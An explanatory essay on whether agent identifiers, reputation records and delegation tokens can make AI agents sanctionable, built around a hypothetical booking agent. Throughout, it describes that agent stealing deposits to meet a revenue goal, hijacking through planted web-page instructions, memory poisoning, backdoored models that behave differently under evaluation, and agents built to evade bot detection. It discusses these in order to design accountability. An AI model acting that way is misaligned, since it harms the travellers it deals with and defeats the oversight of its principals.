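# Agent identifiers and reputation systems: can they make AI agents sanctionable?

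## What does it take to sanction an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and memory so that it can act towards a goal with limited supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly talks to its user, an agent also deals with the outside world. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives phone calls and online purchases as examples. The parties an agent contacts are often strangers, who can't tell whose agent it is.

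An agent has a principal and an operator. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that others can hold accountable for it. The operator runs and configures the agent. The two are often the same party, but if a guesthouse rents a booking agent from a software firm, the guesthouse is the principal and the firm is the operator.

A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes for misconduct, such as a bad rating, a fine or loss of access to a marketplace. Computer scientists who study groups of interacting programs sometimes use the word more broadly. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024), for example, also counts rewards for following a norm. Sanctioning the wrongdoer is different from repairing the damage. A card company may well refund a cheated customer while the cheat goes unpunished. *Designing for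 Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists three other remedies alongside sanctions: putting the failed service right, compensating the victim, and making sure the failure doesn't happen again.

Suppose a booking agent arranges holiday apartments through a messaging platform, where travellers know it by a screen name. It asks for a $200 deposit, reserves the apartment and sends a confirmation. After months of doing this properly, it one day takes the deposits, reserves nothing and keeps the money. The principal may have planned this from the start, or the operator may have botched an update. An outsider may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a web page that it read. Or the agent may have had instructions to increase revenue, and skipping the reservation was the cheapest way to do so. The travellers see the same thing in all four cases.

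### From misconduct to changed behaviour

Punishing somebody for this takes more steps than one might think. Among people, institutions have handled most of them for so long that they are easy to overlook:

1. Someone notices the misconduct. An eBay buyer notices when the parcel never arrives. A passenger who doesn't know the city may never notice that the driver took the long way round.
2. Someone attributes it to an identifier, meaning a label by which others can recognise the same party again. The passenger needn't know the driver's name, because the app stores which account accepted the ride.
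3. Someone records it. The buyer leaves a negative rating, or doesn't bother.
4. Others see the record. eBay attaches a seller's latest ratings to the auction listings, where the next bidder will be looking.
5. They respond. Bidders go elsewhere, or a ride-hailing company closes the driver's account.
6. The response costs someone something. The driver loses a source of income.
7. That party, or others watching, then act differently. The driver takes the short way next time, and so do colleagues who heard about the case.

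*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) gives a similar list of eight preconditions for reputation to work. It adds that past behaviour has to predict future behaviour, and that a new identity has to be hard to obtain, since otherwise a cheat can drop the old name and return under a new one.

Even among humans, with well-funded platforms keeping the records, the chain breaks fairly often, including at the recording step. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) cites a finding that eBay's users left feedback in more than half of transactions, which still leaves many with no record. Some buyers knew what had happened and who had done it but kept quiet for fear of retaliation, because until 2008 an eBay seller could answer a bad rating with a bad rating of the buyer. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz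 and Stahl, 2016) quotes eBay's own announcement that sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers did.

The way a platform combines its records matters too. Uber (2023), in slides on the website of Minnesota's labor department, described a driver's rating as the average of the last 500 ratings from riders, and gave the minimum for Minneapolis–St Paul as 4.5 stars. Suppose the riders a driver cheats give one star and everyone else gives five. Each cheated rider lowers the average by 4/500, or 0.008, so the driver can cheat 62 riders out of 500 and still have a rating of 4.504. Under the same rule, a booking agent could steal roughly one deposit in eight and stay on the platform. Such an average works against habitual rudeness or dirty cars, but it's close to useless against occasional theft, so platforms need another way to handle serious cases. Uber, for example, reserves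 the right to cut off a driver without advance notice after an allegation of unlawful or fraudulent behaviour.

A sanction also has to depend on conduct. A driver who gets bad ratings regardless of how they behave has no reason to change. This is one practical reason to let the accused reply. Cranefield and Oren adopt a three-phase account of accountability, in which a party first reports on its conduct, then answers questions and defends itself, and only then faces a judgment and perhaps a sanction. In the second phase, the party can point to circumstances outside its control. Uber has a rough version of this. It deletes low ratings that riders gave because of price or traffic, and it lets drivers ask for a review of a deactivation.

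Software researchers have written the whole sanctioning procedure as code, which makes it easier to see what the code leaves out. The model that Yan and colleagues build on has a detector that spots regulated actions, an evaluator that decides whether an action broke a norm and what should follow, an executor that applies the sanction, a controller that checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator that revises the norms. In their sample program, an agent called "alice" has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, and there is no emergency, another agent called "bob" has two seconds to fine her, and if he doesn't, the system removes him. The program identifies alice by a fixed name and contains nothing about whether she has any money or minds losing it. Establishing an agent's identity and whether a fine would matter to it is the hard part when the agent belongs to a stranger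 on the open internet.

### Informing and disciplining

A reputation system collects reports of past conduct under an identifier and shows them to future counterparties. This can help counterparties avoid bad sellers. Separately, it can discipline sellers, who behave better because a bad report would lose them business.

Economists call these the signalling role and the sanctioning role. Signalling helps when providers differ in quality but each treats all its clients alike, as a clumsy plumber does. Sanctioning helps when a provider chooses how much effort to put into each job. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Witkowski, 2012) makes the same distinction, between settings where sellers differ in ability and settings where a strategic seller partly determines what the buyer gets.

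A reputation system can inform people about an agent without disciplining the agent at all. Toaster reviews, for example, inform shoppers very well but don't make the toaster work any better. If they discipline anyone, it's the manufacturer.

Something similar can happen with people. Klein and colleagues cite earlier research on eBay in which sellers got more negative feedback just before they left the site than over their whole time there. A natural reading is that someone who has decided to quit stops making an effort. The ratings are still accurate, and a late customer who reads them can still stay away, but the threat of lost future business means little to a seller who doesn't want any. (The causation could also run the other way, with bad ratings driving sellers out. Klein and colleagues say only that the finding is consistent with sellers slacking off.)

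The same study also provides decent evidence that ratings discipline people. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, which ended the retaliation. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009 and measured conduct with a separate set of anonymous star ratings, which eBay had introduced a year before the change and which the new rule did not affect. Once buyers could complain safely, their satisfaction rose significantly, but sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. If the improvement had come from bad sellers leaving, exits should have risen. So it looks as though the same sellers started behaving better, presumably because they preferred taking a bit more care to leaving. However, the sample leans towards professional and semi-professional sellers with many listings, who had plenty of future business to lose, and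 discipline should work best on such people.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

Discipline of this kind is a form of deterrence, which prevents misconduct by making potential wrongdoers expect a sanction. Incapacitation instead removes the means to commit misconduct, so it works whether or not the wrongdoer cares about being sanctioned.

Closing a driver's account both deters and incapacitates. Uber describes blocking someone's access as one of its most serious decisions and one of the most distressing moments for a driver, so the prospect of it should make drivers careful. A blocked driver also can't pick up passengers through the app, whether or not they care about being blocked. Incapacitation can also be partial. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), drivers may lose particular earning opportunities without losing the whole account.

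We rarely need to distinguish deterrence from incapacitation with human drivers, but we do with AI agents. Deterrence requires a party that anticipates the penalty and changes course because of it, while incapacitation requires only that the restriction work. If the booking agent loses access to payments, it can't take deposits, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it. The difficulty is restricting the right thing, because blocking a screen name doesn't stop the agent from returning under another. Hu and colleagues, who hold that reputation cannot work on language-model agents at all, also point out that if one copy of an agent is deleted, an identical one can be running seconds later.

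Both come after something has gone wrong. A platform can also make the wrong impossible for everyone from the start, which Yan and colleagues call regimentation. For example, it could hold every deposit itself until the traveller has the keys. That's probably the better fix for this theft, but regimentation only covers wrongs the platform's designers anticipated, and an agent that can take open-ended instructions can go wrong in many ways.

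### Nothing but a screen name

So who could be punished for the missing deposits, if a screen name is all that anybody has?

The travellers discover the theft only when they arrive, perhaps weeks later, and find somebody else staying in the apartment. They can attribute the theft to the screen name, but this is weak evidence because an attacker can copy the name of somebody else's AI system (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *IDs for AI Systems*). They can post warnings, but people on other platforms won't see them. The platform can block the name, but whoever was behind it can get a new one, possibly for free.

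No court can fine the agent itself because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities. The agent also has no money to pay a fine. The principal and the operator are better candidates for sanctions, but the screen name doesn't identify either of them. The best clue is the account that received the money. Banks have to check who their customers are, so an investigator might be able to identify a person that way, but they might not go to the trouble over a few $200 deposits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a report on a closed workshop of lawyers, technologists and former officials, describes the general problem as a growing "traceability crisis", in which agents act without a stable identity or clear affiliation.

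A human travel agent who pocketed deposits would be much easier to sanction, because the person who made the promise is also the one who was supposed to carry it out, remembers the deal, has the money and gets sued. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) makes the general point that service contracts bundle a lasting identity with a duty to perform, control over the work, liability and a claim to payment. For engineered agents, identity, memory, authority, ownership and payment rights can all go to different parties. In the booking case, the platform might control the screen name, the software firm the memory, and the guesthouse the bank account. A penalty on one of them may not affect the other two.

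### An identifier, a record and a link to a principal

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that AI agents need infrastructure comparable to what states created to make people and firms traceable. They point out that the Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames in the 4th century BCE so that it could tax people, and that firms today have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. The proposals for building such infrastructure for AI agents differ a good deal in detail, but they add three main things.

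An agent identifier is a label, usually backed by a cryptographic key, that lets others recognise the agent across interactions. With it, travellers could be confident that the agent they are reporting is the one that took their money. A record of past dealings under that identifier lets the next traveller see what happened to the last one. A verified link to a principal allows the sanction to fall on the person or organisation behind the agent.

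In a 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues combine an identifier for a particular running copy of an AI system with attributes that can include its past incidents and the company that runs it. The link between an agent and the person or company behind it needn't be public. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would let anyone's software verify that an identified legal person stands behind an agent, while the registrar keeps that person's identity confidential.

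If the booking agent gets all of this, the pressure could fall on the agent itself or only on the people behind it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) name these two possibilities in *How to Count AIs*. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, so that humans take more care. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself as a lasting entity with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on it directly.

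They think thin identity won't be enough, and they argue by analogy. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company usually can't foresee such a thing or watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee knows the plan and can simply drop it. Likewise, they say, a careful principal often can't predict or monitor what an agent will do, so the law needs some way to give the agent its own reasons to refrain. Hadfield and Koh add that few liability systems hold people responsible for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent.

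The analogy assumes that sanctions influence the agent as they do the employee. Prison interferes with nearly anything a person might want, but a bad rating influences an agent only if the agent has goals that last long enough for the rating to interfere with them and takes the rating into account when it acts. Arbel and colleagues accept the first condition, and call thick identity the harder of the two problems.

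It is hard to tell from results alone whether a sanction worked on the agent itself. Suppose the thefts stop once the booking agent has its identifier, its record and its link to the guesthouse. The owner may have feared a lawsuit and had the software firm rewrite the agent's instructions. The platform may have cut off the agent's access to payments. Or the agent may have checked its own rating and begun honouring its bookings to protect that rating. Travellers would notice the same improvement in each case, but the sanction would have worked on the agent only in the last one.

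## What does an agent identifier identify?

What a bad record can predict, and whom it can hurt, depends on what the identifier names. The booking agent's identifier could name the language model, the whole set-up the operator has built around the model, a single conversation, the operator's account, or every agent the operator runs.

### An identifier for each running copy

In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues attach identifiers to instances. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. They chose this unit because two sessions with the same system can behave very differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one of them. Their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure adds tools and memory to the definition and compares an instance to a running program, which the operating system can monitor or restrict individually.

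The identifier is a string in two parts. One part is the same for every session with a given system, and the other is unique to the session. The string is useful because of the information that comes with it, which can include past incidents, the company that runs the system (the deployer), the results of safety tests, the agent's instructions, and links to any other instances it has created. Different parties could see different parts of this information. For example, a deployer might reveal the user's identity only to government authorities.

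An incident history could cover one session, one user, or every session with a particular version of GPT-4. So if the booking agent steals a deposit, the theft might go on the record of a single conversation or of a product with many customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start by linking to the incidents of the system as a whole, and add records for single instances if future instances last longer. That makes sense for chat sessions, which are mostly over before anyone could look up their history. But it means that the record would at first describe the product, and a traveller would learn little from it about the particular agent they're dealing with.

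An identifier could also carry certificates. The 2025 paper suggests certifying which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles sensitive information. But a certificate is only useful if the certifier is reliable. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified.

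Dishonest operators won't volunteer an identifier, even if honest ones might, so most of the demand has to come from others. Chan and colleagues expect it from three groups. Governments want to investigate fraud, and could make banks ask for identifiers before large transfers. Online services want to keep out malfunctioning agents. Businesses and individuals may want to deal only with agents they can check, and could have their own software do the checking. The precedent is the web browser, which warns people about websites without a valid security certificate and so puts those sites at a disadvantage.

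For now they recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They think agents without identifiers should still get access, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests. They leave open how identifiers would work for people who run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to issue one.

### A signed request, step by step

Others can copy a name, so an agent needs a way to prove that an identifier is its own. Existing tools do this only in part. A login token identifies an agent to only one service, while IP addresses change and several users can share one.

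Web Bot Auth is an attempt to do better for web traffic. It goes back to a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, by Meunier (2025), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*. The current version, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose the software firm behind the booking agent adopts it, and the agent visits a hotel's website:

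1. The firm generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures, but can't produce them.
2. The firm publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. The agent requests a page from the hotel and adds three lines to the request. One gives the URL that leads to the firm's directory. Another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The last is the signature.
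4. The hotel's server fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy. It does so over an encrypted connection, which establishes that the keys really come from the firm's website.
5. The server picks out the right key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, it can log the request under the directory's URL.
6. The hotel decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent. The protocol has no rules about this.

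A successful check shows that somebody who holds a key from that directory signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anybody authorised the request. It also doesn't show that a language model took part. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity.

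The signature also may not cover the page the agent asked for or the data it sent. At a minimum, it covers only the name of the hotel's website and the agent's own URL. Anyone who intercepts such a signature can reuse it on the same website, with a different message, until it expires. The sample signature in the draft lasts about three hours, and the draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. To prove that the agent placed a particular order, the hotel would need a signature that also covers the contents of the order. The draft allows this but doesn't require it, since most automated requests have no contents to sign.

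The identifier in this scheme is the URL rather than the key. The firm can therefore replace its keys regularly without losing its record, but it can also abandon the URL and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent that, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

So far, nobody independent has vouched for the agent. That would require a credential, which is a statement about the agent that an issuer has signed and can withdraw. For example, an auditor might confirm that the agent can't spend more than $500 at a time. The agent would send this statement with its request, and the hotel would check both the auditor's signature and the agent's. Web Bot Auth could carry the statement, since an agent can add lines to a request and sign them too. The hotel would still need a reason to trust the auditor.

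Descriptions that operators write themselves are at the other extreme. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different companies find and work with one another, uses an "Agent Card" to describe each agent. According to Hu and colleagues, these cards are self-authored, and the protocol hides the agents' inner workings by design. The booking agent's card might advertise apartments with a guaranteed refund even if no customer has received one. Signing the card would show who wrote it, but wouldn't make it accurate. A signed web request contains much less information than a card, but the website can check it.

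### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 prominent agents, of which only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 published a stable user-agent string (the name a program gives to websites) and a range of IP addresses, so a website could check one against the other. Six others used a string like the Chrome browser's and residential or local IP addresses, which made their traffic look like a person's. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Six supported A2A, all of them platforms for businesses.

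These figures come from public documents, and the researchers didn't test the agents' behaviour, so some agents may do better or worse than their documentation suggests. The Index also predates the September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth, so more agents may sign their requests now.

Agents have a good reason not to identify themselves, since many websites try to block bots. Browser Use, one of the agents in the Index, is marketed as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, because it didn't identify itself as an agent.

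Websites can't simply treat a missing signature as suspicious, either. Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature, and that an unsigned request may come from a person, a program or somebody hiding. A hotel website that blocked all unsigned requests would lose most of its customers. So as long as few agents identify themselves, an agent that behaves badly can leave off its identifier and go unnoticed among the other unsigned requests.

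### Five things an identifier could name

Suppose that the booking agent does identify itself, and that it has stolen some deposits. What would the bad record mean?

If the identifier names the model, the record covers every agent built on that model. Most agents in the Index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the thefts would count against many unrelated coding assistants and customer-service agents. The model's developer would want to know if agents built on it tended to steal in similar situations. But the record would not help a traveller choose between two booking agents that both run on GPT.

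A configuration is more specific, consisting of the model together with its instructions, tools and memory, which jointly determine how the agent behaves. The parts other than the model can matter a lot. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that giving ChatGPT a persona could make its output up to six times as toxic. A bad record for a configuration would mean that this combination tends to steal, which is what a traveller wants to know. But the threat of a bad record is a weaker deterrent here, because an operator can write a new configuration in an afternoon.

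If the identifier names an instance, the record shows that one conversation went wrong. That could help when an attacker has hijacked a session that is still running, because others can break off contact with it. It doesn't help much with the stolen deposits, because the travellers discover the thefts weeks later, when the session is probably over.

An account is a name that somebody controls, such as a profile on a platform or a wallet on a blockchain (used by ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries). A record of theft means that something acting under that name stole. As with a shop's bad reputation, the account's owner can lose a lot of business, but the record doesn't show whether the thing that stole is still there.

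The broadest option is a fleet, meaning all the agents of one operator or provider. A Web Bot Auth identifier can easily cover a whole fleet, because under the draft an agent's provider owns the signing key. A provider that wants websites to tell two of its agents apart has to give each its own key and directory. A signature from ChatGPT Agent shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which user was behind it. If a website blocks ChatGPT Agent's URL because one user committed fraud, it blocks all the other users too.

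One could instead group agents by the person they act for. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which analyses a national identity system for agents in China, explains that without such a grouping, platforms can't ban a person, because that person can simply register new agents. Nor does a bad reputation carry over from one agent to the next. But a body in the Chinese scheme that holds one lasting reference per person can link all of that person's agents and build a profile of what those agents do. Separate references for each agent would prevent this but make it harder to cut off or trace several agents at once.

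### When the agent changes

All five options work reasonably well as long as the agent stays the same. The table shows what happens to its record when the agent changes. The row for instances follows the rules Chan and colleagues suggest, where those rules apply.

| Identifier names | Model upgraded | Instructions rewritten | Memory wiped | Agent copied | Agent creates sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
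| Model | New record | Same record | Same record | Shared record | Shared if they run on the same model |
| Configuration | New record | New record | New record | Shared until a copy changes | Separate records |
| Instance | New system part of the identifier | Same record while the session lasts | New record | New record, with a link to the original | New records, with a link to the parent |
| Account | Same record | Same record | Same record | Shared if the copy has the key | Shared if they use the account |
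| Fleet | Same record | Same record | Same record | Shared record | Shared if the same operator runs them |

Upgrades are routine and rarely malicious, but a record from before an upgrade describes a different model. Chan and colleagues therefore want the system part of the identifier to change with the model. If a user retrains a model for their own purposes, the result should get a new system part with a link to the old one. Deployers may not keep identifiers up to date, however. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its properties. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index don't have one fixed model, because they let customers choose between models from different providers.

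Rewritten instructions are harder to notice. The booking agent's operator could add one sentence about increasing revenue without changing the agent's model or account, and only a record tied to the agent's configuration would show the edit.

Whether an agent's record is still a good guide after a memory wipe depends on what the memory had to do with the theft. If the model and its instructions were the cause, the agent will probably do the same thing again in the same situation, so the record still applies. But the memory may have been the cause. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents just by sending them queries, and it succeeded 98.2% of the time. In that case, wiping the memory fixes the problem, and a record that survives the wipe makes the agent look worse than it is. Either way, the agent has no trace left of what it did, so it couldn't connect a bad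 rating to its own conduct unless somebody told it.

Suppose the operator runs 1,000 copies of the booking agent and one of them steals. A shared record would show one bad copy in a thousand, while separate records would leave 999 copies with no sign of the theft. Pooling the records seems right if the cause is something all the copies share, because any of them would have done the same in that copy's place. If an attacker hijacked one copy, the rest probably have the same weakness, which a traveller would also want to know about, even though pooling looks unfair to them. Chan and colleagues suggest separate identifiers with a link between them, which would keep both kinds of information. But a user can easily avoid the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session, and the deployer may never notice that one continues the other.

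A user can deliberately create the same problem with sub-agents. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several different deployers to make them. If each sub-agent's identifier links to its parent, the police can trace a call back to the original agent, and from there to the user. If one of the deployers doesn't issue identifiers, the police can't trace its sub-agent's calls this way, but the phone company could block those calls by refusing to connect callers without identifiers.

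Conversely, a single identifier can represent a team of agents that run on different models. Web Bot Auth lets several parties sign the same request, so a website could see that more than one was involved. But Meunier and Major warn that one signature on top of another doesn't show that either party authorised the other.

### The container and the configuration

Hu and colleagues think these cases show a mistake that all current identification schemes share. An agent's configuration determines its behaviour, but the schemes identify what Hu and colleagues call the container: a registered name, a wallet, or the address where others can reach the agent. An operator can change the configuration without changing the container. A rating is useful only if the thing that earned it is still there, but after such a change the old ratings stay with the name even though the agent behaves differently.

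They direct this argument at, among others, Chan and colleagues, who had compared agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers. An aircraft is a stable physical object. Modifying it leaves traces and requires a new certification, so a tail number with a maintenance history accurately describes the aircraft. An agent, however, can change overnight without outsiders noticing.

Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit the gap:

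- In config-swap laundering, the operator earns a good record with a careful configuration and then replaces it with one that keeps the deposits. Something similar happens with no bad intent whenever a cloud provider updates a model without telling anybody.
- Clean-slate laundering, also known as whitewashing, is the familiar trick of returning under a new name.
- In fork laundering, somebody copies a trusted agent, modifies it and runs it under another name. They needn't have access to the original's files, because researchers have shown that one can approximate a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. The copy then benefits from behaving so much like the original.

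Only config-swap laundering depends on the difference between container and configuration. Clean-slate laundering would exist even if everyone could verify every configuration. Fork laundering seems less of a threat to a reputation system, because the copy starts with no record of its own. A traveller who checks the record will see a newcomer, so the copy mainly fools people who judge an agent by how it talks.

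Config-swapping isn't unique to agents either. A restaurant can replace its chef and keep its stars, but the owner still has a reason to choose a good chef, because customers will leave if the food gets worse. Hu and colleagues discuss a similar objection about corporations, and reply that a corporate reputation works because there are people behind it who can lose money, jobs or their freedom. That seems right, but it also means that a record attached to a container can discipline whoever controls the container, if that person has something to lose. Config-swapping is a much stronger objection to the idea that the record predicts what the agent will do next, or that it disciplines the agent itself.

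An agent's record also becomes outdated much faster than a restaurant's, even if their owners have the same incentives. Replacing a chef takes weeks, and regular guests will taste the difference, but an owner can replace a system prompt in seconds and the agent may sound exactly as it did before.

### Proving which configuration is running

Hu and colleagues recommend tying the identifier to the agent's configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would then automatically trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.

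The basic tool is a hash, a short string computed from a set of files. Changing a single character in the files changes the hash completely. The software firm could publish the hash of the booking agent's configuration next to the agent's ratings. But by itself the hash shows only which files the firm computed it from, so the firm could publish the hash of the honest version and run a different one.

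Hardware attestation closes this gap with a special processor. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the agent starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with this key. A traveller's software can check the signature with the manufacturer's help and compare the hash with the one on the record. The firm can't fake the result without breaking into the chip, though everyone has to trust the manufacturer. If the agent uses another company's model over the internet, the firm's chip can attest only to the instructions, the tools and the memory. The model's provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would have to attest to the model on its servers.

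A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to let the firm prove that a program with a certain hash produced a certain output, without revealing the program. That would suit firms that regard their instructions as a trade secret. Hu and colleagues consider a 2025 scheme of this kind to be the most serious effort so far. However, producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the program, and language models already take a lot of computation to run.

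Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a method that needs no special hardware. They combine a hash of the model with a cryptographic identifier for the particular agent, because agents from the same release share a model hash. They then add a behavioural fingerprint based on measurements such as the agent's response time and refusal rate. If the measurements no longer match what the documentation suggests, somebody may have swapped the model.

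In one example from Ramil and colleagues, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220. The system flags this, but they acknowledge that the cause might be a malicious change or just a busy server. The system could also miss a malicious change. A booking agent with one new sentence in its instructions could steal travellers' deposits while its response time and refusal rate stayed the same. Measuring something closer to the misconduct, such as how many bookings fall through, would catch more, but that means going back to keeping a record of past dealings.

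None of these methods deals with hijacking. If instructions planted on a web page hijack the booking agent, its files and their hash stay the same. To reflect the hijacking, the fingerprint would have to cover everything the model is reading at that moment, which Hu and colleagues don't think is realistic.

### How large a change should reset the record?

Even if the proofs work and require few resources, somebody still has to decide which changes count. Hu and colleagues mention this "granularity problem" but leave it open.

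If every change makes an agent count as a new one, hardly any agent will have a record. An agent with a memory changes whenever it stores something, so the booking agent would count as new after each booking. Operators would also hesitate to fix security holes, because they would lose their good reputation with each fix.

Worse, a reset wipes out bad records as well as good ones. An operator whose agent has stolen deposits could correct a typo in the agent's instructions and start again with no record, and the cryptography would confirm that the configuration was new. An automatic reset would thus let dishonest operators escape their records without having to change names.

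If only large changes count, someone has to measure their size, and the amount of text changed is a bad measure. The operator could replace the agent's entire guide to Lisbon without making it any less honest, while a single added line about keeping deposits from travellers who seem unlikely to complain would make it steal. A better measure is how much the agent's behaviour changes, which requires testing it again after each update, roughly as happens with aircraft. But an aircraft can't recognise a test flight, whereas researchers have trained language models that behave well under evaluation and differently when they see a particular trigger, as Hu and colleagues point out. An operator who knew the tests could also write instructions that get the agent through them.

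A partial solution is to link the records of successive versions rather than reset them, much as Chan and colleagues suggest for retrained models. A traveller might then see that the current version has handled 40 bookings without complaint, and that the previous one handled 3,000 and kept 12 deposits. Travellers, or more likely their software, could decide how much weight to give the old version's record.

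A reputation system could also treat good and bad records differently. Praise would belong to the agent's configuration and lapse when that changes substantially, while complaints would stay with the operator's account. An operator could then no longer use an old good record to sell a new bad agent, or get rid of complaints by editing a configuration file. Honest operators would still lose some of their reputation with each big update, but that may be fair, since nobody yet knows how the new version behaves. However, complaints only hurt operators who can't open another account, and proofs about the agent's software can't prevent them from doing so.

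## How is an agent traced to whoever answers for it?

One way to give complaints consequences is to link the operator's account to a person or company that others can take to court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on how hacking law applies to agents. Masnick (2026) reports on Techdirt that the court treats a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses a computer system. It is hard to work out which person that is.

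To trace an action to whoever answers for it, an investigator needs to link the action to an agent and the agent to its principal. In the case of the stolen deposits, a payment request signed by the booking agent could link the theft to the agent, and a registration record naming the guesthouse could link the agent to its principal. An investigator with only the registration record would know whose agent it is but couldn't show that it took the money, while one with only the payment request would have good evidence against the agent but wouldn't know whom to sue.

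A platform can lower an agent's rating or block its identifier without knowing who is behind it, but a fine or a lawsuit requires knowing whom to fine or sue. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that ruining an agent's reputation doesn't return its victims' money, and that even close monitoring of an anonymous agent can still leave them with no one to sue.

The more often an agent has to leave proof of what it did, the more reliably its actions can be traced to it. A messaging platform could ask for proof once per session, with every request or with every message. If it asks once per session, it can show that a booking agent was connected on Tuesday evening. If the agent signs every message, a traveller can also prove that it promised an apartment for $200. However, the signatures also let the platform link everything the agent does there. Some harmful actions leave no signature.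 If the agent lies to a traveller by phone, the traveller will need ordinary evidence, such as a recording.

### Passing authority from a person to an agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to build the link from agent to principal out of tools that many websites already use. People use the OAuth 2.0 protocol when they let one program get at their data in another, for example when they allow a calendar app to read their flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect extends it so that people can log in to a website with an account they have elsewhere, such as a Google account. South and colleagues add the agent to this arrangement. Suppose the owner of the guesthouse wants the booking agent to take deposits through a payment service:

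1. The owner logs in to an identity provider such as Google. The provider issues an ID token, which is a signed digital statement about who the owner is.
2. The owner registers the booking agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what the agent can and can't do.
3. The owner signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, lists what the agent may do (say, take deposits of up to $300) and has an expiry date.
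4. The agent presents the tokens to the payment service. The service checks that they are valid and that they allow this deposit, and keeps a record.

If a deposit later goes missing, an investigator can use the payment service's record to find the delegation token, which identifies both the agent and the owner. How much that helps depends on what the provider knows about the owner. South and colleagues allow for a link to an email account, as is common with apps today, or to a stronger form of identification. If the owner opened the email account under an invented name, the investigator may well get no further.

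The limits in the token matter too. Under the law of agency, which is about human agents, a principal can be liable for something they never authorised if an outsider reasonably believed they had. With a delegation token, the payment service can check what the owner authorised instead of relying on appearances. If the booking agent tries to take $900, the service can see that the owner didn't allow it.

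Tracing is harder when the agent passes work to another agent. Suppose the booking agent leaves refunds to another company's accounting agent, which then instructs the payment service. South and colleagues suggest that the accounting agent translate the instructions it receives into precise permissions, such as read-only access to one table of transactions. The owner or the booking agent would approve these permissions, and the accounting agent would later provide a receipt for what it did. An investigator would need those approvals and receipts to trace a refund from the payment service back to the owner.

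*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension of the login protocol, has stricter rules for such chains. Whoever receives a request has to check every step from the owner down to the last sub-agent, and nobody in the chain may pass on more authority than they have. If the owner allows refunds of up to $500 and the booking agent passes on only $200 of that, the accounting agent can't refund $300. The chain also narrows the search after a theft. If the accounting agent refunded $200 to a stranger, the chain shows who gave it permission to make refunds of that size. The investigator can start by asking the company that runs the accounting agent why the agent picked that recipient.

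### When everyone uses the same key

Most agents today don't have such a chain. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the existing standards, explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that authority is transferred only once, from one program to one service. An agent that acts while its user is asleep and delegates work to sub-agents doesn't fit either assumption. In practice, developers either let the agent reuse its user's token or give it a permanent key with broad permissions.

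Both shortcuts break the link from action to agent. If the booking agent and its sub-agents all use the owner's token, the payment service's log looks as if the owner had made every refund personally. If money is stolen, an investigator who has only this log can't tell whether the owner or an agent took it, so the owner could blame an agent for their own theft or be blamed for an agent's. That may not matter much to a court that would hold the owner liable either way, but the owner needs to know which agent was responsible to fix or replace it.

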